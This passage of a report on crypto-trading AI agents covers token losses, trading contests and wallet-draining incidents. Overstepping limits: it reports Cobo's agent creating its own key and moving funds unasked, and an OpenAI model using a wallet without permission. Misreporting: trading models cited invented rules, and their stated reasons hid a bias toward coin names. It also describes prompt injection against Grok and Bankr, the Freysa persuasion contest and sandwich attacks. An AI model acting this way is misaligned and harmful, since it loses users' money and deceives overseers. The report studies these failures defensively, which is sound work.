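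Yu and colleagues think early insiders and large investors took most of the gains. This is plausible, since people who buy before a boom make the most from it, but the study didn't identify the wallets' owners. Its method also exaggerates how unequal the results were. Suppose Maria buys 1,000 coins at 1 dollar, moves them to her second wallet when the price is 5 dollars, and still holds them when the price falls back to 1 dollar. She has made nothing, but the method records a gain of 4,000 dollars in one wallet and a loss of 4,000 dollars in the other. Such transfers don't change the overall total, but they add a big winner and a big loser.

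The agents' tokens fell by an average of 93 per cent from their highest prices. SOL, which anyone could have bought instead, fell 54 per cent from its peak to its lowest point in the study period. Yu and colleagues compare the pattern of gains and losses to that of a Ponzi scheme, in which early participants profit at the expense of later ones, but they stress that they aren't accusing the projects of running one.

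### One project accounts for most of the loss

Yu and colleagues give the number of holders and the average result for each project. The last column shows each project's total, which is the product of the two. These totals add up to a loss of about 191.6 million dollars, which matches the published figure.

| Project | Wallets | Median result | Average result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | −$3.93 | −$14 | −$4.5 million |
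| Truth Terminal (GOAT) | 287,946 | −$0.01 | +$84 | +$24.2 million |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | −$0.19 | +$38 | +$8.5 million |
| Big PharmAI | 27,104 | −$1.85 | −$874 | −$23.7 million |
| Lola | 21,038 | $0.00 | −$141 | −$3.0 million |
| ICM | 20,745 | −$21.05 | −$723 | −$15.0 million |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$29.69 | −$16,614 | −$165.8 million |
| bAInance Labs | 6,920 | −$0.24 | −$1,172 | −$8.1 million |
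| kotopia | 3,344 | $0.00 | −$23 | −$0.1 million |
| TOPKEK | 2,051 | −$0.10 | −$28 | −$0.1 million |
| Nuclease DAO | 440 | −$10.07 | −$9,061 | −$4.0 million |

Aiccelerate DAO had about 1 per cent of the wallets and 87 per cent of the net loss. One of its wallets lost 56.7 million dollars, about a third of the project's total. The 915,000 wallets outside Aiccelerate lost about 26 million dollars between them, or 28 dollars each on average.

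It is doubtful that people lost 166 million dollars on Aiccelerate's token. When buyers lose money on a token, it normally goes to the people who sold to them. But only 6.2 per cent of Aiccelerate's holders, about 620 wallets, made a profit, and none made more than 28,900 dollars. Together they made at most 18 million, so most of the money is unaccounted for. The main sellers may be missing from the data. Or some wallets may have received tokens free or cheaply and the method recorded them as bought at the market price, in which case much of the loss never happened. The token peaked at a market capitalisation of 275 million dollars, so a wallet that received a fifth of all the tokens for free near the peak would have shown a loss of about 55 million once the price collapsed. The largest recorded loss was about that size, but the published figures don't show whether free tokens explain it.

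Most holders lost money even if Aiccelerate is excluded. More than half of the wallets lost money in every project except Lola, where 44 per cent did and most of the rest broke even, and kotopia, where 37 per cent did.

The study puts the holders' combined peak gains at 3.85 billion dollars in one passage and 2.4 billion in several others. It also puts the peak gains of ai16z's holders alone at 2.45 billion, so the lower figure may cover only ai16z. Either way, most of the gains existed only on paper, because 2.45 billion is close to the ai16z token's peak market capitalisation and must have consisted mostly of unsold coins.

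### Did the treasuries really gain 34 million dollars?

Three of the 11 treasuries were in profit: ai16z, Aiccelerate and Zerebro. Yu and colleagues describe the treasuries' gains as "paper gains", but ai16z's treasury was nearly empty by November 2025. Nearly all of ai16z's gain must therefore have been recorded as sales, unless the figures cover different wallets.

But those sales may only be transfers between wallets. Suppose a stranger sends ai16z's treasury a million coins worth one cent each, and the project moves them to another wallet when the price reaches a dollar. The method records a purchase for 10,000 dollars and a sale for a million, so the treasury shows a profit of 990,000 dollars, although no money has changed hands. If the project had instead sold the coins and paid its developers with the money, the ledger would show real sales, but the treasury would look just as empty.

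The 34.3 million probably includes real profits, gifts and transfers, in unknown proportions. Part of it may also have come from token holders. ai16z's treasury held its own token, and if it sold any during the boom, its gain was money that the buyers later lost.

Even when a treasury makes a real profit, its token holders may not benefit. Aiccelerate's treasury was in profit while its holders had the largest recorded losses. The reverse happened with Truth Terminal, whose treasury showed a loss while GOAT's holders were ahead by 24 million. Yu and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable way for a treasury's profits to reach its token holders.

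### Models trading against the market

Contests avoid most of these problems, because the organiser sets each model's starting balance and can see what is left at the end. Nof1, a research firm, launched one called Alpha Arena on 18 October 2025. According to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*, six language models each received 10,000 dollars to trade in live markets for 17 days without human input. The crypto news site ForkLog (2025) published the final balances shared by Nof1's founder, Jay A. Zhang.

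| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −45.6% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −57.9% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −58.7% |

Together the models lost about 30 per cent of their 60,000 dollars, ending with about 42,300. Jiemian puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62 per cent, which may differ from other figures because it was taken at a different time.

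These results suggest that the models were bad at trading, but not that Qwen was good at it. Each model had one attempt, which lasted less than three weeks. Losing more than half the money that quickly usually means making very large bets, which make the ranking depend heavily on luck. If Nof1 had repeated the contest, a different model might well have won.

The next round, Season 1.5, ran for two weeks, ended in early December 2025 and had a different winner. According to a second report by ForkLog (2025), the winner was a model that Nof1 had entered anonymously and then revealed to be Grok 4.20. It made money in each of four competitions, gaining 12 per cent on average. GPT-5.1 came second and Gemini 3 third. Zhang's announcement gave a return only for the winner, so it doesn't show whether the models as a group made money.

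A profit in all four competitions is better evidence of skill than Qwen's single win, but it isn't strong evidence. If eight models each had an even chance of making money in each competition, independently of the others, a particular model would have a 1 in 16 chance of making money in all four, but the chance that at least one of the eight would do so is about 40 per cent. The four competitions also ran at the same time, so a model that bet on rising prices in all of them could have made money in all four or lost money in all four. That makes four profits by luck even more likely.

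### 3,505 vaults in a closed market

The largest experiment with real money was DX Terminal Pro, which the research group DXRG ran on the Base blockchain for 21 days in February and March 2026. DXRG (2026) said in a press release during the event that over 1,500 people had deposited more than $6.1 million. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by DXRG members about their own product, gives a final count of 3,505 funded vaults (blockchain programs that hold a user's money).

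Every vault used the same model, Qwen3-235B, which chose 12 to 15 times an hour whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Users couldn't pick trades themselves, but they set five sliders, including ones for trade size and how long to hold a coin, and wrote strategies in plain English or other languages. They could also withdraw uninvested ether, pause the agent, or order an emergency sale. The agents could trade only 12 memecoins, which DXRG had launched for the event. From the second week, the coin with the lowest market capitalisation was eliminated every few days, and its holders received compensation.

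Barton and colleagues report that the agents made about 300,000 transactions worth about 20 million dollars in total. Of the trades that passed the system's checks and went to the blockchain, 99.9 per cent went through. That figure measures whether the software sent trades correctly, not whether the trades were good ideas.

Barton and colleagues don't report in their main text whether the vaults made or lost money overall, but in every group of active users, most people failed to make a profit. They count a vault as profitable if it was worth more at the end than the user had put in, after fees. The highest rate was 41 per cent, among the 87 owners who set the sliders and wrote strategies but never used the chat.

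Users who gave the agent specific instructions, such as when to sell, were 4.2 times as likely to make a profit as those who just asked it to beat the market or pick winners. If no more than 41 per cent of any group made a profit, at most about 10 per cent of those who gave vague instructions did. Barton and colleagues warn that users chose their own instructions, so those who wrote precise ones may also have been better traders. The event therefore partly tested the users' judgement.

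The rules of the event made it very hard for the vaults to make money as a group. Only the agents could trade the 12 coins, so any ether that one vault gained by selling came from another vault. Each trade also cost 2.3 per cent in fees, or about 460,000 dollars on 20 million dollars of trading. Unless DXRG returned some of the fees or added its own money, the vaults together must have ended up with less ether than they started with. They also held coins, whose value depended on what the other agents, or the public after the event, would pay.

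The agents also often made the same trades at the same time. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a coin called FEET within an hour. The agents couldn't communicate, but they all ran on the same model and read the same market data, and each purchase made the coin look more popular to the next agent. When agents sold a coin called POOPCOIN, 438 sales came a median of 9.5 seconds apart. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 episodes in which at least ten vaults sold the same coin within ten minutes. An agent that sells midway through such an episode gets a worse price than those that sold just before, so a strategy that works for one agent may fail when a thousand use it.

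### Why the models made the trades they did

Before launch, Barton and colleagues tested the system on simulated users and found that the model often gave bad reasons for trading. In 57 per cent of its decisions to sell, it cited rules that didn't exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". The model mentioned fees in only 3 per cent of its explanations when the sentence about the 2.3 per cent fee was in the eighth paragraph of the prompt, but in 74 per cent after the team moved it to the first. Some agents then stopped trading because they considered the fee before looking at the market.

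The team fixed many of these faults by rewriting the prompt. Invented rules, for example, fell to 3 per cent of decisions to sell. But some biases were harder to see. In a separate test, the team gave models real market data with the coins' names swapped. The models chose coins named after animals more often, even though their explanations cited the market data. An agent's log could therefore give a sensible reason for a purchase that was really due to the coin's name.

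Models have since become better at sending trades. In another of the team's tests, Claude 4 constructed an Ethereum trade correctly 87 per cent of the time in May 2025, and Claude 4.6 did so 96 per cent of the time in March 2026. With the team's checks and prompts, the figure was 99.9 per cent. These results do not show that newer models are better at choosing what to buy.

Three academic benchmarks summarised by Yu and colleagues had results similar to those of the contests. *StockBench* (October 2025) had models trade shares in the large American companies of the Dow Jones index for four months. Most did worse than if they had bought the shares at the start and held them. *AI-Trader* (December 2025) covered American and Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, and concluded that a model's general intelligence did not make it a good trader. *When Agents Trade* (October 2025) found that the design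 of the agent, such as its tools and memory and whether several agents worked together, affected profits more than the choice of model.

The benchmarks therefore don't rule out a profitable agent. Luo and colleagues (January 2025), whom Yu and colleagues cite, found that a team of cooperating agents managed a portfolio of the 30 largest cryptocurrencies better than a single agent did, though beating another agent is easier than beating the market. The contests and benchmarks also tested models from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well models released since then can trade.

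### Why a good trading agent might still fail its investors

Anyone who builds an agent that trades well and invites others to invest in it has to decide whether to publish its strategy. Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The CoinAlg Bind* that both choices are bad for investors, because insiders can exploit the agent's trades if the strategy is secret and everyone can if it is public. The paper calls any trading algorithm that a group of investors shares a "collective investment algorithm", or CoinAlg, a term that covers ai16z as well as the automated advisers that ordinary investment firms offer. Yu and Zhao co-wrote both this paper and the profit study.

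Someone who knows what an agent is about to buy can profit at its expense by buying first. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 tokens and 10,000 dollars, and an agent is about to spend 1,000 dollars on the token. Without interference, it would get 909 tokens. But if an insider spends 1,000 dollars first, the insider gets the 909 tokens and the price rises. The agent's 1,000 dollars then buys only 758 tokens and raises the price further. The insider sells the 909 tokens for about 1,180 dollars, making a profit of about 180 dollars before fees. Traders call this a sandwich attack because the attacker trades just before and just after the victim.

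Fábrega and colleagues define privacy by how badly the public predicts the agent's trades. If the public thinks the agent is equally likely to buy or sell when it is certain to buy, the gap between the public's probabilities and the true ones is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A strategy is private if the average gap across market situations is above zero. The paper defines fairness by comparing an insider who can predict the agent's trades perfectly with an outsider who knows only what the public knows. Both can trade just before and after the agent. The strategy is unfair if the insider has some chance of making at least a set amount more than the outsider.

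Their first theorem is that an unfair strategy must be private. If an insider can make more money than an outsider, the insider must know something the public doesn't. Publishing the whole strategy therefore guarantees fairness, meaning that nobody has an advantage over anyone else. A secret strategy can also be fair, because the secret information may be useless. For example, if an agent's trades are tiny compared with the pool, knowing about them in advance is worth nothing after fees.

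But if the strategy is public, anyone can run a copy of it, predict the agent's next trade and attack it. The agent could defend itself by setting a price limit just above the current price, so that its trade fails if someone buys first. This would work if the agent and attacker met only once, and Fábrega and colleagues prove that publishing the strategy would then cost the agent nothing.

In practice the agent and the attacker meet repeatedly, so the attacker can make a threat. Suppose the agent expects to make 100 dollars a day. The attacker announces that unless the agent raises its limit enough for the attacker to make 20 dollars, the attacker will push the price above the limit every day and block all the agent's trades. The agent is better off accepting and keeping 80 dollars than making nothing. Carrying out the threat would cost the attacker money, so the agent might not believe it.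 Fábrega and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker commits to it in advance, for instance through a blockchain program that carries it out automatically. They prove that, under this assumption, the attacker can force the agent to give up some of its profit in every round, but the theorem doesn't give the amount.

One simulation used real Ethereum market data from June 2024 to July 2025 to estimate how much profit attackers could take from an agent that always knew future prices. In one run, an attacker who copied the agent's trades one step ahead took nearly all the profit it would otherwise have made. In another, sandwich attacks cut its profit by 27.6 per cent. The agent still lost 17.8 per cent when its strategy was secret except for a single leak, which told the attacker, about two minutes before each planned trade, whether the agent would buy or sell.

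Fábrega and colleagues simulated a perfect trader and did not catch any real insider doing this. They note that truly public strategies of this kind don't yet exist, and that outsiders can't observe the private ones. The word "bind" also overstates the result, since secrecy makes insider trading possible but not inevitable. A private agent with an honest operator can be both profitable and fair, but investors can't tell whether the operator is honest.

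Yu and colleagues suggest that the trade-off helps explain why token holders lost money, but it doesn't fit those losses very well. Fábrega and colleagues' theorems are about people who exploit an agent's trades. The holders lost money on the agent's own token, and could have done so even if the agent had never traded.

An ordinary fund can keep its strategy secret because the law punishes managers who trade ahead of their clients. Crypto agents mostly lack this protection. Allen and colleagues still expect them to keep their strategies private, because publishing them would sacrifice too much profit. They think the priority is to limit what insiders can take.

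Fábrega and colleagues propose some partial remedies. An agent could secretly choose a range of good trades and let a public program inside a TEE pick one at random, or pick the time at random, so that even the creator wouldn't know exactly what was coming. The resulting trade might sometimes be slightly worse. They also suggest paying anyone who can prove that information is leaking. Before each trade, a whistleblower would publish a prediction of whether the agent was about to buy or sell. If both were equally likely, 20 correct predictions in a row would happen by luck only about once in a million attempts, so a long enough streak would prove that the whistleblower had inside information.

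## How have agents lost money they were given?

Insiders who trade ahead of an agent take its money gradually, but some agents have sent away most of a wallet's contents in a single payment because of their own mistake, a break-in or a stranger's message. Nobody could reverse these payments, and a spending limit enforced outside the model would have prevented most of the damage.

### Lobstar Wilde's gift

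Around 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 worth of SOL. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash wanted it to turn this into $1 million and told it to make no mistakes. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the framework most of Moltbook's agents used, and had its own X account and trading tools.

Within hours, strangers had created a memecoin called LOBSTAR in the agent's honour. They sent 5 per cent of all the tokens to its wallet and arranged for it to receive trading fees from the coin. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR for people who begged it for money on X, then mocking them in public.

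On 22 February an X user asked the agent for 4 SOL, about 320 dollars, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent the user all it had, 52,439,283 LOBSTAR.

Reports conflict on why the agent sent so many LOBSTAR tokens. HodlFM, a crypto news site, reported a suggestion from an X user called Branch that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth roughly 4 SOL, but sent 52.4 million because of an error with decimal places. A blockchain stores an amount of a token as a whole number of its smallest units. LOBSTAR has six decimal places, so one token is a million units, and software that assumed nine decimal places would send a thousand times too much.

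Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, instead traced the mistake to a crash that morning. OpenClaw keeps an agent's current conversation separate from its long-term notes, which are stored in files. When the conversation gets too long, the software prompts the model to save anything important to the files, then replaces the older messages with a summary. But the conversation contained a tool name of more than 200 characters, and the company running the model rejected every request that included it. Saving notes and writing a summary both require a successful request, so the agent never saved its notes, and Pash had to start a new session.

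The new session still had the files describing the agent's personality and tools. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. From these it learned the routine of giving tokens to beggars, but not that its wallet already held about 52 million LOBSTAR. It bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR for the man with the uncle and checked the balance only afterwards. It mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them.

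*Uncle was pinched by a lobster* (Chloe, 2026) lists both explanations as contributing failures, but Pash's fits the facts better. The agent sent its entire holding. A decimal error would have multiplied the intended amount by a thousand, and the result would have matched the wallet's balance only by coincidence. The transfer would have failed if the result were larger than the balance, and some tokens would have been left if it were smaller. The supposed intended amount of 52,439 tokens doesn't quite fit either. At the price on which most reports base the loss, those tokens were worth about 442 dollars, whereas estimates of the value of 4 SOL that day range from 320 to 366.

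Only Pash has the agent's logs, and he gained from the attention. Some X users suspected a publicity stunt, but HodlFM found no public confirmation.

The agent had enough information to catch the error. At the market price, 300 dollars would have bought around 36,000 tokens, and its balance was about 1,500 times that. Pash thinks an agent should check its balance before and after a transaction. Chloe argues that this kind of failure is harder to prevent than prompt injection, because filtering incoming messages doesn't help. She is right, since the beggar asked only for 4 SOL and the agent was willing to give it. But the damage is fairly easy to limit. A rule blocking gifts of more than 500 dollars would have stopped this one, whatever caused the error, provided it covered LOBSTAR as well as stablecoins.

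### What the gift was worth

Pash gives the loss as $450,000 in his article's title and $400,000 elsewhere in the article. The best figure for the paper loss is $441,788, which HodlFM reports as the tokens' market value at the time of the transfer (about 0.84 cents each).

The lowest common estimate, 250,000 dollars, comes from the agent's own post on X, where it described the gift as "a quarter million dollars". In the same post, the agent said it had tried to send four dollars, but the man had asked for 4 SOL, so the post isn't a reliable source for amounts. A value of 250,000 dollars would mean a price of 0.48 cents per token. HodlFM cites market data showing that LOBSTAR later rose from 0.38 cents to about 1.1 cents, so it did trade at about that price at some point.

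The man sold all the tokens within about fifteen minutes and got roughly 40,000 dollars, or 9 per cent of their paper value. Under the pool formula described earlier, a seller would get that percentage for selling ten times as many tokens as the pool holds. HodlFM reported that the coin's market capitalisation dropped to around 600,000 dollars, then recovered to more than 8 million. When SolanaFloor published its article, the tokens he had sold were worth almost 550,000 dollars on paper.

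The agent therefore probably lost about 40,000 dollars in spendable money, because it would have had to sell the tokens in the same market. Pash had paid for only the last few hundred dollars' worth of them. The gift did not include the SOL he had given the agent, although his summary, "I gave my agent a wallet with $50,000 and lost $450,000", suggests that the agent lost his money and much more.

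The mistake may even have been profitable. Articles about it attracted traders, and SolanaFloor counted about $42 million in LOBSTAR trades within 24 hours, which generated fees for the agent's wallet. Pash reported that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. He didn't say how much of this was in SOL and how much in LOBSTAR, so some of it may also have been hard to sell.

### A break-in at AIXBT

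AIXBT, the agent that suggests trades on X, lost its money to an intruder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, someone got into its operators' control panel at 2 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025 and queued two prompts telling the agent to transfer money. It sent 55.5 ether, worth about 106,200 dollars. Ether is easy to sell, unlike Lobstar Wilde's memecoins, so the thief could have sold it for close to that amount.

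The ether was in what the operators called a simulation wallet, which they used to build model portfolios. The ether was worth about 30 times as much as the money Yu and colleagues found AIXBT managing eight months later.

0rxbt, who maintains AIXBT, said that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation" and that the intruder hadn't reached the core systems. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) quotes this statement but suggests that the attacker coaxed the agent into paying through a series of social media posts. The article appeared on the day of the theft, before anyone had released a detailed technical account.

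The maintainer's version is more likely. It matches the Incident Database's description, and the team responded as if to a break-in by pausing the dashboard, changing servers and moving its keys. But the maintainer had a reason to protect the model's reputation, because AIXBT's token fell by more than 21 per cent that day.

The intruder deceived the model only in the loose sense that it followed instructions from someone who had no right to give them. Those instructions arrived through the same channel as the operators' real ones, so the model would have made the payments even if it had ignored every stranger on X. Training it to resist manipulation therefore wouldn't have helped. A payment limit would have helped only if the intruder couldn't change it from the same dashboard.

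Many developers make such intrusions hard to trace by relying on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to other programs. Wang, in *AI Agents Expose Crypto Wallet Security Gap*, cites a survey in which 45.6 per cent of teams used shared keys for their agents. If five programs use the same key, the owner can't easily tell which of them sent a false instruction, and cancelling the key cuts off all five.

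An intruder can also tamper with the messages between an agent and its language model. TEE_HEE's creators had to trust OpenRouter to pass on the model's replies unaltered. Wang reports that researchers documented 26 services of this kind secretly inserting harmful instructions, and that one such incident drained $500,000 from a client's wallet. If that is right, the theft was much larger than AIXBT's, but it needs confirmation because Wang's article is wrong about the cause of a bigger theft, at the company Step Finance.

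### Grok's wallet

In May 2026 a stranger took money from a wallet linked to Grok, the AI company xAI's chatbot, which answers questions on X, without breaking into anything. The wallet came from Bankr, a service whose agent carries out crypto transactions for people who send it messages on X. Bankr had created it automatically, as it does for every X account that interacts with it.

BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that text from an outsider misled Grok into posting an instruction to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens. Bankr's agent treated the post as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens to the outsider's address. The outsider quickly sold them.

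In this prompt injection, the outsider misled one agent and a different agent paid. Bankr's software received its instruction from the right X account, just as AIXBT received its instructions from the right dashboard.

Bankr's founder said xAI had no administrator for the wallet, and control of it depended entirely on Grok's X account. Bankr also said it held no keys to the wallet. This would be a reasonable arrangement for an ordinary user, who decides what to post, but Grok replies to strangers all day, so anyone who could influence one of its replies had a chance to spend the money.

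Estimates of the amount differ, as they did for Lobstar Wilde. BeInCrypto's headline figure is about $150,000, but its article puts the tokens' value at nearly $174,000 when Bankr sent them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, which dates the transfer to 4 May, puts it at about $200,000.

Bankr said about 80 per cent of the funds had since come back. If the tokens were worth 174,000 dollars, about 35,000 is still missing. A group representing DRB holders disputed Bankr's friendly account of the return. It called the transfer theft and said the attacker had offered to return the money only after the community had identified him. The recovery depended on identifying and pressuring the attacker, so it might have failed against someone who had hidden better.

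An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok, to stop one language model from passing a stranger's instructions to another. Bankr's developers lost this protection when they rewrote the software from scratch. After the theft, they restored a stricter version and added optional controls, including a setting that stops replies on X from triggering any action. This setting only helps wallet owners who know about the danger and turn it on. It's not clear who would turn it on for a wallet like Grok's, which has no administrator.

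### A contest to persuade an agent

About 18 months earlier, the Freysa contest had deliberately shown how persuasion can empty a wallet. Its organisers put a language model in charge of a pool of ether, told it never to transfer the money and invited the public to persuade it to do so. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and whoever succeeded would win the whole pool.

The AI agent Freysa lost its prize money in a contest that the developer Simon Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, describes as a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive. The contest opened on 22 November 2024, and the price of a message rose to 444.36 dollars. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the winner got the model to misinterpret the function that approved transfers. By then 195 people had made 482 attempts. Bitcoinist puts the prize at 13.19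 ether, worth about 47,000 dollars at the time, while Willison puts it at about 45,000 dollars.

Freysa refused 481 of the 482 messages, or 99.8 per cent, but one failure was enough to lose all the money. If every message had a 1 in 500 chance of working, regardless of what came before, the chance of at least one working would be about 62 per cent over 482 messages and about 98 per cent over 2,000. Real attackers can do better, because they learn from each refusal.

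Freysa's players paid for each message, and at the final price a message was worth sending only if its chance of success was better than 1 in 106. Bitcoinist reported that 70 per cent of each fee went into the prize pool. If the pool had no other source, the players together paid about 67,000 dollars for a 47,000 dollar prize. Messaging an agent on X is usually free, so an attacker there can keep trying even if the odds of success are very low.

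The contest was also unusually open. Willison is sceptical of challenges that rely on a hidden prompt, but Freysa's instructions and source code were public. Publishing them made the game fairer, but it also makes 482 messages a poor estimate of how long a secret prompt would have lasted.

Players chose to put money into the AI agent Freysa's prize pool, which someone was supposed to win. *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an automated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes the payout as harm to property, which is hard to accept given that the players had agreed to those terms. Freysa belongs among the losses only as a test of how well a written instruction protects a wallet. If the organisers had wanted to keep the money in the wallet, they could have left out the transfer function, and no message could then have released it.

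### An agent that made its own key

An agent can also lose money while trying to carry out a legitimate instruction. The main example comes from Cobo, which makes crypto wallets and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *The $2 Lost in "Shadow Custody"* (2026) describes an incident that Cobo says it came across while testing wallets for agents.

A user told an agent to buy 2 dollars' worth of tokens that would pay out if Spain won. The tokens were on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events by buying "yes" or "no" tokens. The user's money was in a multi-party computation (MPC) wallet, in which several parties each hold part of the key and sign together.

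Polymarket needed a signed message. The agent's software kit wrote and signed messages in one step, which required the agent to have its own private key, and this agent had none. Cobo says that the MPC wallet could have signed the message another way, but the agent wrongly concluded that this was impossible. Without asking, it generated a new private key, moved 2 dollars in stablecoins to an address created from it and placed the bet with the new key.

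The purchase went through, but the tokens were at an address the user had never heard of, and the user's own balance was zero. The user learned what had happened only by asking where the money was. Cobo calls this "shadow custody" and warns that the key to such an address may exist only in the agent's temporary memory. If the session had ended first, as Lobstar Wilde's did, nobody could ever have moved the tokens again.

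Cobo doesn't name the model or identify the transaction, and it uses the story to argue for the kind of controls that wallet companies sell. But the steps are technically plausible, and OpenAI, which doesn't sell wallets, has disclosed a similar incident. On 26 June, an internal research model that OpenAI had asked to update a crypto trading app used a wallet without permission to pay the fees for testing the app, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The tokens were on a test network and had little real value.

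The OpenAI model used a wallet nobody had given it, whereas Cobo's user had given the agent access. But both went beyond their permission by working around an obstacle to finish a task.

A spending limit wouldn't have stopped Cobo's agent, because the user had asked it to spend exactly 2 dollars. A list of approved recipients would have, since a newly created address couldn't have been on it. Among other checks, Cobo proposes an independent system that would forbid agents to generate keys. A wallet company can't really enforce such a ban, because an agent can generate a key by picking a random number on any computer it runs on. But the company can protect the user by refusing to send money to the resulting address. Cobo also suggests alerting the user whenever assets move to a new address, which would at least have spared this user the search.

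### Did agents lose 45 million dollars in 2026?

In the spring of 2026, a claim circulated that flaws in AI agents had cost 45 million dollars that year. The known losses are small by comparison, and the articles that give the figure differ on what it covers.

*The $45M AI Agent Exploit That Changed DeFi Security Forever* (Noda, 2026) attributes a $45 million loss to a single attack. Attackers supposedly fed false prices to trading agents, whose reactions drained pools across DeFi within minutes. Noda doesn't name an agent, a pool or a transaction, though a theft of that size should leave a trail on a public ledger, and security firms usually publish the addresses. The article comes from a company that sells blockchain services to developers, and it ends with an advertisement for them.

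Wang reaches the same total by adding about 40 million dollars stolen from Step Finance, a service for managing investments on Solana, to 5 million from scams against Coinbase customers. Noda treats the Step Finance theft as a separate incident on top of the 45 million, so the two accounts can't both be right.

The evidence doesn't suggest that an agent caused the Step Finance theft, although Wang and Noda both blame agents with too many permissions for transferring more than 261,000 SOL. Tom's Hardware's *$40 million worth of crypto stolen from Step Finance* reports that, according to the company, someone compromised its executives' devices and used them to carry out the theft. *Explained*, Behnke's (2026) analysis for a security firm, also gives compromised devices as the root cause and says they probably exposed the private keys, which would have let the thief take the funds without deceiving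 an agent.

The size of that theft is also uncertain. The security company CertiK valued the stolen SOL at $28.9 million, Behnke puts the total at about $30 million, and Step Finance put it at about $40 million.

The Coinbase part doesn't count either, because the scammers deceived people rather than agents. The $45 million figure for Coinbase is real, but it is from the wrong year. According to the security firm Halborn, the blockchain investigator ZachXBT reported that thieves had stolen that amount from the exchange's users in the first week of May 2025. Someone may have attached this number to a story about agents, but there is no proof of that.

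Other details changed between the articles. Noda reports that in a simulation, one compromised agent corrupted 87 per cent of the decisions made by agents that relied on it. Wang writes instead that an attacker can corrupt 87 per cent of a single agent's own decisions, and doesn't mention a simulation. Noda also lists the theft of 5 million dollars from Makina Finance as an AI failure, but describes a series of loans and price manipulations against blockchain programs, which didn't require any agent to make a mistake. These articles aren't good enough evidence for any total.

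The documented cases add up to much less. The table leaves out Freysa because its payout was a prize. The last column estimates how much spendable money was lost in the end.

| Case | Cause | Value when sent | Estimated final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde | The agent's own mistake | $441,788 | About $40,000 |
| AIXBT | A break-in at the dashboard | $106,200 | About $106,200 |
| Grok and Bankr | A misleading message | About $174,000 | About $35,000 |
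| Cobo's user | An improvised key | $2 | At most $2 |
| Total | | About $722,000 | About $181,000 |

Lobstar Wilde accounts for more than half of the total paper loss, but AIXBT accounts for more than half of the final loss because it lost ether and nobody returned any of it. The Grok estimate may be too high because it assumes that the missing fifth of the tokens could have been sold at the quoted price.

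These totals are a minimum. The three large cases involved popular accounts on X, where thousands of people could watch the payments as they happened. Neither a user whose private agent sends 300 dollars to the wrong address nor a company that sells agents has much reason to report the loss. The 500,000 dollar theft that Wang reports would more than triple the final loss if true.

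## Why do people fund agents, and what else do agents pay for?

People kept giving agents money in 2026, even though most agent tokens had collapsed and several agents had sent their funds to strangers. Only some of people's reasons for funding agents depend on the price of a token.

### What the funders want

Some people fund agents out of curiosity. In August 2026 a developer in Poland gave an agent 21.50 dollars in USDC, a server and the job of covering its own costs. In *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, an appeal for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund, the developer explains that AI companies test in closed simulations whether models can acquire resources, but "I wanted to see what happens with a real bill." Curiosity also seems to have motivated Andy Ayrey, who accepted Marc Andreessen's grant for Truth Terminal but called its ability to transact the least interesting part of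 the project.

Some people fund agents as art. *AI agents*, a guide on the Ethereum project's website, describes Botto, software that makes images and has a community vote for the best ones. Voters earn tokens for taking part, so profit may attract some of them.

Luna, a virtual influencer on Virtuals, shows how a wallet can bring publicity. According to the crypto media company Bankless, Luna aimed to reach 100,000 Twitter followers and could reward them from its wallet. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, reports that Coinbase's Brian Armstrong supported the feature. Luna made its payments on Base, a blockchain Coinbase built, so the publicity also helped his company.

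People are less open about wanting to profit from an agent's token, but developers on Virtuals came close to saying so when they complained that the standard launch gave them no way to raise capital. Trading taxes have also paid creators tens of millions of dollars.

Others pay to be entertained. Freysa's players spent up to $444 on a single message, though they also hoped to win the prize. Users funded 3,505 vaults in DX Terminal Pro, where the agents could win ether only from each other.

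The newer products are sold on convenience. Coinbase wants users to trade by instructing an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT, without opening a trading screen. Christopher (2026) writes in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that the language model for an agent running day and night can be expensive, so an owner would like the agent to earn enough to cover the bill.

Sigil Wen, who created an open-source agent called automaton, wants software to act without a person's permission. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he argues that models are already capable enough, but that a person still has to log in or approve a payment whenever an agent rents a server or buys a web address. He also argues that if people are going to build such agents anyway, it's safer to do it in public.

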